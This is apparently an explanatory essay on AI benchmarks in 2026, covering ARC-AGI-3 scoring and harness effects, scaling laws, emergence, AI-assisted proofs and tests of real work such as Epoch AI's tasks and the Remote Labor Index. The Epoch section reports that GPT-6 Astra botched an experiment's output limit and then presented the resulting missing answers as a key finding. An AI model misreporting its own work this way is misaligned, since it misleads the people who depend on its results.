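The score depends on how many actions a player needs, as a measure of how efficiently it learns. If people complete a level in $h$ actions and the model needs $a$, the model's score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. It can get slightly more than full credit for a level by using fewer actions than people, but this can't make up for levels it fails to complete. Later levels count for more: level 2 has twice the weight of level 1, level 3 has three times the weight, and so on. Suppose that a model completes only the first three levels of a six-level game, matching people on levels 1 and 3 but taking twice as long on level 2. It scores

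$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 1}{1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6} = \frac{4.5}{21} = 21\%$$

To set the human baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game. The baseline for a level, $h$, is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten completed every level. A typical person would score much less than 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, about the score for completing every level with 44% more actions than the baseline.

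### The harness dispute

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, no leading model scored above 0.5% on its semi-private games. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. A model that completed just the first two levels of every six-level game, as efficiently as people, would score 14%.

OpenAI thought this was strangely low for a model that had solved an old problem in mathematics and completed the game Pokémon FireRed. It found that the harness was partly responsible. After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. Since a grid has 4,096 cells, the record could hold at most 42 grids,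 fewer than the 50 actions a person can take to finish a single late level.

OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other summarises a long record instead of cutting it off. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

The foundation had chosen a minimal harness so that it could compare all models under the same conditions and measure the intelligence of the model, not of the people who had designed software for it. In its own tests, a harness that a Duke University team had built while looking at three of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but left it at 0% on a different one. Scores on the public games are especially easy to raise. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness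 Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) got Claude models to write each game's rules as a program and plan with it. They also used a stronger model to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the better result.

OpenAI's settings, by contrast, contain nothing specific to ARC-AGI-3. By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the foundation had decided to report two scores. One comes from its standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to write. The other comes from its "provider adapter", which uses the company's own system for preserving reasoning and summarising long records. The table combines the foundation's results with December figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

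| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

On the standard harness, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points, and Gemini 4 Argon comes last of the three. Faisal gives no adapter score for Fable 5.2, so we can't tell which model would score highest if all three used an adapter. But ranking the models only by their highest listed scores would put GPT-6.2 Astra first, Gemini 4 Argon second and Fable 5.2 last.

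ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports Astra's scores with different amounts of reasoning. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including with reasoning off. On the standard harness, it scored 35.2% with reasoning off but only 17.5% with a little reasoning. A likely explanation is that a model with reasoning off thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model that reasons privately loses whatever it doesn't write down.

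So the standard score partly measures how well a model takes notes. That is a useful skill, and the foundation believes that a future general intelligence should manage under these conditions. But human testers remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next, so the adapter, which preserves a model's reasoning, matches their conditions more closely. Each company's adapter works differently, though, and the preserved reasoning is hidden, so it is hard for outsiders to find out why one model beats another.

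### The 2026 contest

Contest entries must run without internet access on limited hardware, which excludes the leading commercial models. In December, Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25% on the private puzzles. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports this result. Four teams passed the 85% target that nobody had reached in 2025. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%.

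One of the top entries combined a large open model with a lot of engineering. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, compressed a 176-billion-parameter Qwen model to fit on the contest's hardware. For each grid puzzle, several copies of the model independently wrote and tested programs to transform the grids, and another process inspected their solutions and revised the answers. In the games, the model tried a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules. It kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Frieder did not train the model on the test games. The entries scored 87.22 and 75.56 on the public leaderboards.

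Tufa Labs, which also led the games track at midsummer, had a small open model write and run Python code to play the games. ARC Prize reports that the team found hand-made tools hurt the model, and credited its gains to better base models and to showing the model the board as a picture as well as text. If other teams had the same experience, much of the rise from 24% to 91% on the grid puzzles came from companies releasing stronger open models rather than from new ideas about how to solve the puzzles.

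A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. NVIDIA's winning model in 2025 was about 50 times larger and scored 24% on the private puzzles. Case and Danger's program, which has no neural network, searches for short rules that reproduce the examples. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles, and 31.53% on the contest leaderboard when combined with NVIDIA's 2025 entry.

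### Have models learned to learn?

The best evidence that models have acquired the ability is how few actions they need. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A system that searched blindly would need far more. Before launch, the foundation expected models to keep needing more actions than people, even in games they could complete. It now accepts that this was wrong.

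Astra's notes also look like those of a system that has identified a game's rules. In s5i5 it recorded which cells controlled which parts, and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step is a colour. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it had a different harness that let it run code. It wrote one program to find its way, others for combat and the patrols' movements, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. These rules were specific to tu93, so Astra had to work them out from the game itself, however much it had practised on others.

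The comparison with people is less fair than it looks. The foundation paid its testers $5 for each game they solved, however many actions they used, so they had little reason to think hard before every move. The models aren't told how they will be scored either. Only actions count toward the score, so a model can reason at any length between them. Astra's run at maximum effort cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game, while a human attempt cost about $13. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the decision to measure efficiency only in actions "opinionated".

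Developers may also have trained their models for this type of task. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how they could do this for the grid puzzles. A model would invent new puzzles and solve them, a program would check the solutions, and the model would train on the successful reasoning, with the process repeated millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only digits and never mentioned ARC-AGI, yet in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours those digits stand for in ARC-AGI.

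There is no similar evidence about the games, but Astra's score came six months after the foundation had published 25 of them and explained the design of the rest. Keeping games private stops developers from training on the answers, but they can still generate thousands of similar games. The foundation also checks for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private games, but it has contradicted itself about which set is harder. Its April report says that the private games are much harder, whereas its later testing policy says that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. Sol did better on the public games. That would be normal if the report is right, but it could be a sign of training on those games if the policy is right.

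Practice doesn't rule out ability. A person who has played hundreds of puzzle games still has to work out the rules of the next one, but does it faster. Under Chollet's definition, however, practice counts as experience and should lower the result, and only the companies know how much practice their models had. OpenAI offers some evidence that the skill isn't confined to coloured grids. Sol also beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended, though that data may have included a great deal about the first Slay the Spire.

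The small systems suggest that the tests are also narrower than their name implies. A model with 76 million parameters, far too small to hold much knowledge of the world, can solve a third of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model trained from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. Vakde points out that every concept needed for the ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles already appears in the training puzzles. Chollet could reasonably reply that learning so much from so little is exactly what he wanted to measure, but such a model has learned one kind of task, and its score doesn't show whether it could learn any other.

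Success on one version has not always carried over to the next either. In March 2026, the foundation considered the leading models excellent at reasoning because of their progress on ARC-AGI-2, yet all of them scored below 1% on the games. High scores on the earlier puzzles had overstated how general the models' ability was. The harness probably caused part of that failure on the games, however, so the low scores probably understated what the models could do.

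On balance, Astra's results are strong evidence that a model can now work out the hidden rules of a small, unfamiliar world and act on them at least as efficiently as people do. They are much weaker evidence of a general ability to learn. The foundation agrees that Astra isn't proof of general intelligence, and notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. A better test of general learning would be to try models on a new kind of task as soon as it appears, before anyone has had a chance to practise.

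### ARC-AGI-4

The foundation plans to release its next version, ARC-AGI-4, in the first three months of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas and not just the application of known ones. The foundation is also considering how to test whether AI systems can improve themselves. Both will be harder to score than a grid puzzle or a game, partly because designers can't write an answer key in advance for a task that requires an idea nobody has had yet.

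## Whether scaling up prediction produces understanding

GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, but like every language model it started as a program that predicts text. Researchers disagree about how far better prediction alone can take such a system. Optimists argue that predicting text well enough requires understanding what the text is about. Critics reply that a system can predict very well by matching patterns, and that those patterns fail outside its training data. Both sides broadly agree on how fast prediction improves as models grow.

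### What a scaling law predicts

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its prediction error, or loss, is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%.

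A scaling law relates this loss to the size of the model and the amount of training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the start of a sentence doesn't fully determine how it continues. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

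Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla to test their results. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values the size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, which gives a loss of about 1.94. Doubling the parameters multiplies the size term by $2^{-0.34}$, or 0.79, and doubling the data multiplies the data term by $2^{-0.28}$, or 0.82. Doing both takes about four times the computation and lowers the loss by 0.046, to 1.89. The typical probability of the right token rises from 14.4% to 15.1%. Further scaling could not raise it above 18.5%, the value that corresponds to $E$.

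The published constants are slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and found that the formula with the published constants fitted them badly, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. With their corrected constants, the same doubling lowers the loss by only 0.034. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes the original experiments well, but its predictions get worse the further it is extended to larger training runs.

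Even a perfect scaling law would predict only how well a model predicts text similar to its training data, as Kearns points out. It would not predict how well the model does at particular tasks. Gopher, an older model, had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but was trained on much less data, using about the same amount of computation. The formula predicts a higher loss for Gopher, 1.99, and Chinchilla's average on MMLU was more than 7 points better. But Chinchilla did worse in four of the 57 subjects: college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and moral scenarios. Most of these tests are short, so this may be chance.

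*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that only 18 of 46 tasks improved smoothly and predictably with scale. On the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or fell. One reason, identified in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), is that multiple-choice scores also depend on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong answers. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30% and that of a wrong answer from 15% to 35%. Its loss on the right answer improves, but it now gets the question wrong.

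Loss is a better guide to a model's abilities when developers keep the training data the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes research in which models with the same loss had similar abilities despite differences in size and design, as long as they had learned from the same data. A developer who adds more code or mathematics to the data can't assume that models with the same loss will have similar abilities.

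### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Some abilities seem to be missing from small models and then appear in larger ones. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call these abilities emergent and argue that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, including three-digit addition, until they reached 13 billion parameters. Dangerous abilities might also appear without warning if useful ones can.

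Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the jump usually comes from the scoring rule. Suppose that a sum has a five-digit answer, that a model gets each digit right with the same probability, and that it scores only if all five are right:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
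|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 4 |
| 40% | 1% | 3 |
| 60% | 8% | 2 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. The first model would probably score exactly 0% on a 100-question test, which would hide the little ability it has.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted errors digit by digit, the sudden improvement became gradual, and when they used many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, relied on one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

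But scoring rules don't explain every sudden improvement. Wei and colleagues had objected that models also improve suddenly at choosing between a few options, where no answer is partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice marking is all-or-nothing too, since it ignores how much probability the model gave the right option. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested this reply on two collections of exam questions. They found that the probability of the right option, like accuracy, stayed flat until the loss fell below a threshold, then began to rise. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all of them.

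The all-or-nothing score is also often the one that matters, since a sum with one wrong digit is useless to an accountant. A gradual measure is useful mainly as a warning that the all-or-nothing score is about to rise. Neither a sudden nor a gradual rise in scores shows whether a model understands arithmetic, because the model could memorise sums suddenly or learn a general method slowly.

### The optimists' case

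The main argument that prediction produces understanding is that an accurate predictor of text has to model whatever produced the text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has given the example of a detective novel that reveals the murderer's name on the last page. To predict that name, a model has to follow the plot and weigh the clues. Addition is a more precise example. There are nearly $10^{20}$ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than any model could memorise, so a model that reliably predicts their sums must have some method of adding.

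Optimists also appeal to history. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that can use more computation have repeatedly beaten systems built on human knowledge. In chess, programs that searched huge numbers of positions defeated programs that imitated how experts think, and something similar happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

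The language model GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause, and proposed changing them. According to Wei and colleagues, a later model, PaLM, succeeded without a major redesign once it had 540 billion parameters.

The argument from prediction, however, shows only that a *perfect* predictor would need to follow the plot, not that any real model does. Suppose that only one token in a thousand depends on careful reasoning, and that a model learns to reason so well that the probability it gives the correct token in those cases rises from 10% to 90%. Its loss falls by $\log(9)/1{,}000$, or 0.0022, about a twentieth of the reduction Chinchilla would get from the doubling above. So a model can improve its predictions a great deal by learning about spelling, style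 and common facts, without reasoning any better. The same calculation also helps the optimists, because a very large gain in ability could accompany a tiny fall in loss.

### The critics' case

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, was making the critics' argument long before language models. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he discussed simple neural networks trained to copy binary numbers. All the training examples were even, so they ended in 0. When given an odd number, the networks changed its last digit to 0. A person who had seen the same examples would probably have copied the number correctly. The networks had learned what the examples had in common but not how to copy numbers in general, and testing them only on even numbers would not have shown the difference.

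Modern training data covers so much that this kind of failure is harder to find. That coverage is also behind Chollet's complaint that developers can produce skill by adding data. A model that has seen examples close to almost any question people ask may seem to have a concept when it has only learned a very large number of cases.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is more concerned with how we test machines. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and suggests adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals, who can't explain themselves either. The interview's introduction mentions Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. He tapped out correct answers with his hoof, but he was reacting to small movements by people who knew the answer.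 Only a new test with questioners who didn't know the answer exposed this.

We can test claims about understanding in the same way, by looking for behaviour that pattern matching would not produce. A system that understands a problem should give the same answer when irrelevant details change. If it has a concept, it should be able to both define and use it. If it has found the rule behind its data, it should need very little help to apply that rule to a new question.

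### Irrelevant details

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, tested the first of these on school word problems. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. In a second test, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

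| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74% | 75% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 77% |

New names and numbers made little difference to the best models. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the drops in that column, for new names and numbers, are not significant under a statistical test that other researchers prefer. The drops in the last column are far too large to be chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were probably matching patterns from their training data, in which nearly every number in a word problem matters.

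This separates models from people less cleanly than it seems to, because children also learn to expect every number in a problem to matter. In a French study from around 1980, most pupils calculated a ship captain's age from the numbers of sheep and goats on board. A careful reader could also wonder whether some of the added clauses were meant to affect the answer.

The results are now mainly of historical interest. The best model lost 19 points and the worst of the four lost 55, so the weakness was already shrinking in 2024. This is a reason to expect current models to do much better, though it doesn't show how much better. For the same reason, the experiment can't support the broader conclusion that language models can't reason formally.

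### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests models for consistency. It first explains why a short exam works for people. People misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways, and examiners choose questions that catch them. Someone who believes that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions reveal the mistake. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, it may pass the exam anyway. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

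Seven models were asked to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly by deciding whether something was an example of the concept, producing an example of their own, and editing an example so that it did or didn't fit.

| Task | Average failure rate | Best model | Worst model |
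|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising examples | 55% | 47% | 66% |
| Producing examples | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Editing examples | 40% | 29% | 52% |

The first row looks worse than it is, because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that guessing would count as 100%. The models gave the wrong answer about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Still, that is a high rate for a concept they had just defined correctly. GPT-4o, for example, explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

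The method assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it, which is doubtful for some of the tasks. Many readers could explain that a Shakespearean sonnet has fourteen lines in iambic pentameter but would struggle to write one. The recognition task is fairer, though its psychology examples came from Reddit posts, and experts had to judge which biases they showed. The rhyme example is the hardest to dismiss because GPT-4o correctly classified its own answer as wrong.

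All seven models are old by the standards of late 2026, and only DeepSeek-R1 was a reasoning model. It was best at recognising examples but tied for worst at editing them, so learning to reason at length had not removed the inconsistency by early 2025.

### From orbits to forces

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits, which made it possible to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later found a law of force that explains the orbits:

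$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

In Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies depends only on their masses and the distance between them, so the same short formula covers planets, comets, tides and falling apples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) examined whether a model that learns to predict orbits discovers anything like this law.

Researchers trained a model of roughly GPT-2's size on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict them very accurately. They then gave it a small amount of information about the forces on the planets and examined how it applied this to other cases. A model that had organised its knowledge around forces should need only a few examples, but this one got the forces wrong. The formula that best described its answers made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. According to *From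 Kepler to Newton* (2026), forces did not appear in the model's internal workings even with 20 billion tokens of training data.

A second experiment, by Vafa and colleagues, suggests why. Models trained on the board game Othello tended to treat two positions alike if both allowed the same next moves, even when the pieces were arranged differently. To predict the next legal move, a model needs to tell positions apart only when their legal moves differ. Training therefore favors distinctions that help with prediction, which aren't always the ones that explain the data. This matters in practice because models that did better on the tests of extrapolation also learned related new tasks better.

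In the orbit experiment, changing the model's design produced a representation of force, which adding more data had not done. *From Kepler to Newton* reports that a model developed this representation when it could see only a planet's immediate past instead of its whole path, without having Newton's law programmed into it. The result supports both the critics' view that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a good explanation and the optimists' view that prediction can lead to one.

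These were small models trained only on orbits or games. A current language model can state Newton's law because it has read about it, so the experiment can't show whether such a model would have discovered the law. To find out what current systems can discover, we need questions whose answers nobody knew.

### New mathematics in 2026

Mathematics supplied several in 2026:

| Problem | Open since | What happened |
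|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | An OpenAI model disproved it in May |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | A counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had refuted it by July |
| VP ≠ VNP | Late 1970s | Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs in November |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | A mathematician and Claude proved it in November |

Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture says that the number of pairs of points in a plane exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. According to The Decoder, nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof.

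The Jacobian conjecture states that if a function built from polynomials passes a certain test at every point, then it can be reversed, so that its output determines its input. The counterexample passes the test but can't be reversed. In *A Digestion of the Jacobian Conjecture Counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to check and highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

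VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem. The determinant and the permanent are similar-looking quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Mathematicians have fast methods for calculating the determinant. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained in November that the new proofs rule out a comparably short calculation for the permanent that uses only additions and multiplications.

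The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the number of primes up to any point can stray from a standard estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof of it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Within a day, independent mathematicians had verified the proof with several different checkers. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that after such checks, people must still confirm that the statement in Lean is really the Riemann hypothesis. Two Lean organisations endorsed the proof of the classical hypothesis the next day.

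Retrieving known answers can't explain these results. A model can repeat a bug fix or an exam solution from its training data, but nobody had written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The other ways of inflating a benchmark score can't explain them either, because a plausible style won't get an invalid proof past a proof checker, and a clue in the wording of a problem can't replace a missing step. The models surely reused published ideas, as mathematicians do, but combining old ideas into a proof that experts had failed to find for decades is a large part of what people mean by mathematical ability.

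### Why success in mathematics may not carry over

A system can do extraordinary things in mathematics without being equally good elsewhere. One reason is that mathematics allows it to fail in private. Suppose that a system solves a problem in only one attempt out of a thousand. In 5,000 independent attempts it has a 99.3% chance of solving it at least once, and a proof checker will pick out the success. A lawyer or a manager usually has no such checker, so a system that is right once in a thousand times is useless to them. (Repetition doesn't make the achievement trivial. A blind search would have such a small chance per attempt that even trillions of attempts would fail.)

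Reliable checking also helps during training, because developers can automatically reward correct answers at enormous scale. This is much harder to do for a business plan, whose quality may not be clear for years.

People also contributed to some of the results. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the work. He began with an easier setting, then moved to one where he hoped to combine two ideas, and he says that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof is evidence of what Claude can do with an expert mathematician, and it may be able to do considerably less with anyone else.

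If one ability lies behind all the scores, we would expect gains in mathematics to come with gains in nearly every other area. We can't tell from the proofs alone whether that is happening, since they would look the same if developers had worked especially hard on mathematics.

### More than prediction

These successes also don't show that scaling up text prediction is enough. Developers now follow the initial training with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led a model to correct solutions. Models also reason at length before they answer, and they can run programs or use a proof checker. OpenAI trained o1-preview to reason at length, and it did 14 points better than GPT-4o, released within months of it, on word problems with irrelevant clauses. Since September 2024, much of the progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index has come from such reasoning models.

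Prediction still seems to matter a great deal, because reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the model sometimes finds. It can improve a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, but it can do almost nothing for one that would need a trillion. Pretraining on text may make solutions frequent enough to reinforce. Researchers could measure its contribution by applying the same reinforcement learning to models that differ only in how well they predict text.

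*The Bitter Lesson* fits this history better than the claim that prediction alone suffices. Sutton named search and learning as the two general methods that benefit from more computation, and current systems use both. He has also criticised language models for imitating people instead of learning from their own experience. The history also gives some support to Marcus, who has long argued for combining neural networks with systems that follow explicit rules, and Lean is such a system.

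### What each side got right

The optimists were right that general methods would keep working with more computation, and that nobody would need to program in the relevant concepts by hand. A critic who predicted in 2022 that language models would never settle a famous open problem, because they could only recombine what they had read, would have been wrong.

The critics were right that a high score on familiar questions is weak evidence that a model understands the underlying concept. GPT-4o's score fell by a third when Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant clause to the questions, and Vafa and colleagues' model predicted orbits almost perfectly without learning the law that governs them. The critics were also right to doubt that larger models and more text would be enough, and developers themselves turned to other methods.

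Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "understanding". Some people mean the ability to give correct answers across a wide range of new problems, and by that standard current models understand a lot of mathematics. Others mean having a compact explanation, like Newton's. A third group thinks understanding involves conscious experience. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a person could answer questions in Chinese by following rules without understanding the language. No benchmark could settle a dispute with someone who thinks the same is true of machines.

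The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how the first two meanings of understanding differ. In the first sense, Claude and Alpöge clearly understood enough to prove it. Whether they understood it in the second sense is less clear. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version people could read ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". But the same archive also contains a proof of a more general result about a family of related functions, so the method extends beyond the original problem. People can test whether Claude can shorten the proof, or explain to a mathematician why it works, without first agreeing on what understanding is.

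## What benchmark scores predict about real work

An employer choosing an AI model needs to know how often its work will be good enough to use, but doesn't need to settle whether the model understands anything. A test has predictive validity if its scores predict results outside the test. Psychologists measure this by comparing people's test scores with later exam results or supervisors' ratings, and their estimates of the correlation between general ability and job performance range from 0.22 to 0.51. Researchers who want to do the same for AI have to give models real work and find people to judge the results.

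Newer models do better at nearly everything, so a high correlation between benchmark scores and quality of work across several years of models wouldn't help an employer much. The employer needs a score that shows which of today's models does better work, and how much of a job that model can do.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI, which maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, has also tested models on its own staff's work. Its *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a small first attempt in February, when the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three of his regular tasks. The agents failed at all three. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article that still had so many small errors after about forty comments that Ho preferred to start again.

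*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) expanded this to 11 tasks and six models. The tasks covered graphic design, experiment design, short research reports, interactive data tools and research on data centres. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

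The graders used a rubric, a list of what they would expect from an employee's work. A score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. This is some evidence for the index, because the same two models held the top two places on it when Astra came out.

One task was to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set those models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. An experiment like this can earn credit for working code and a clear write-up even though its main conclusion is wrong.

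A model can therefore score 65% without being able to do 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met mostly the easier requirements, and that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every one of these submissions if they had come from an employee. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only about 1% of the time.

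None of the six models Hong tested in November met the employee standard, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on the index. The index does not define a score at which a model's work becomes acceptable.

### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test built from 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on Upwork, had already completed. The projects include floor plans, product animations, music and data analysis. Each comes with a brief, any files the worker needs and the professional's finished work. The professionals took 28.9 hours and charged $633 on average, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

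Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's version is at least as good. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could technically satisfy them and still fall below professional standards, so even a perfect rubric score may not mean that a client would pay for the work.

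In October 2025, the best AI agent completed six of the projects, or 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Part of the early rise in scores came from a better setup for the agents. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents had an hour for each project and little of the relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their drafts. But the better setup can't explain most of the rise, because Opus 4.5 scored only 4% after the first big improvements to it.

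### Five points on the index, twice as many projects

Fable 5.2 scores 174 on the index, five points above Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which is about four months of progress at the recent rate. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 completes about twice as many projects as either of the other models. Chance can't easily explain this difference, because with 240 projects the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points for Fable 5.2 and 5 for each of the others.

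The single index score correctly predicts the order of the three models by share of projects completed. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra come from different companies, but they have the same index score and complete about the same share. Three models are too few to establish a rule.

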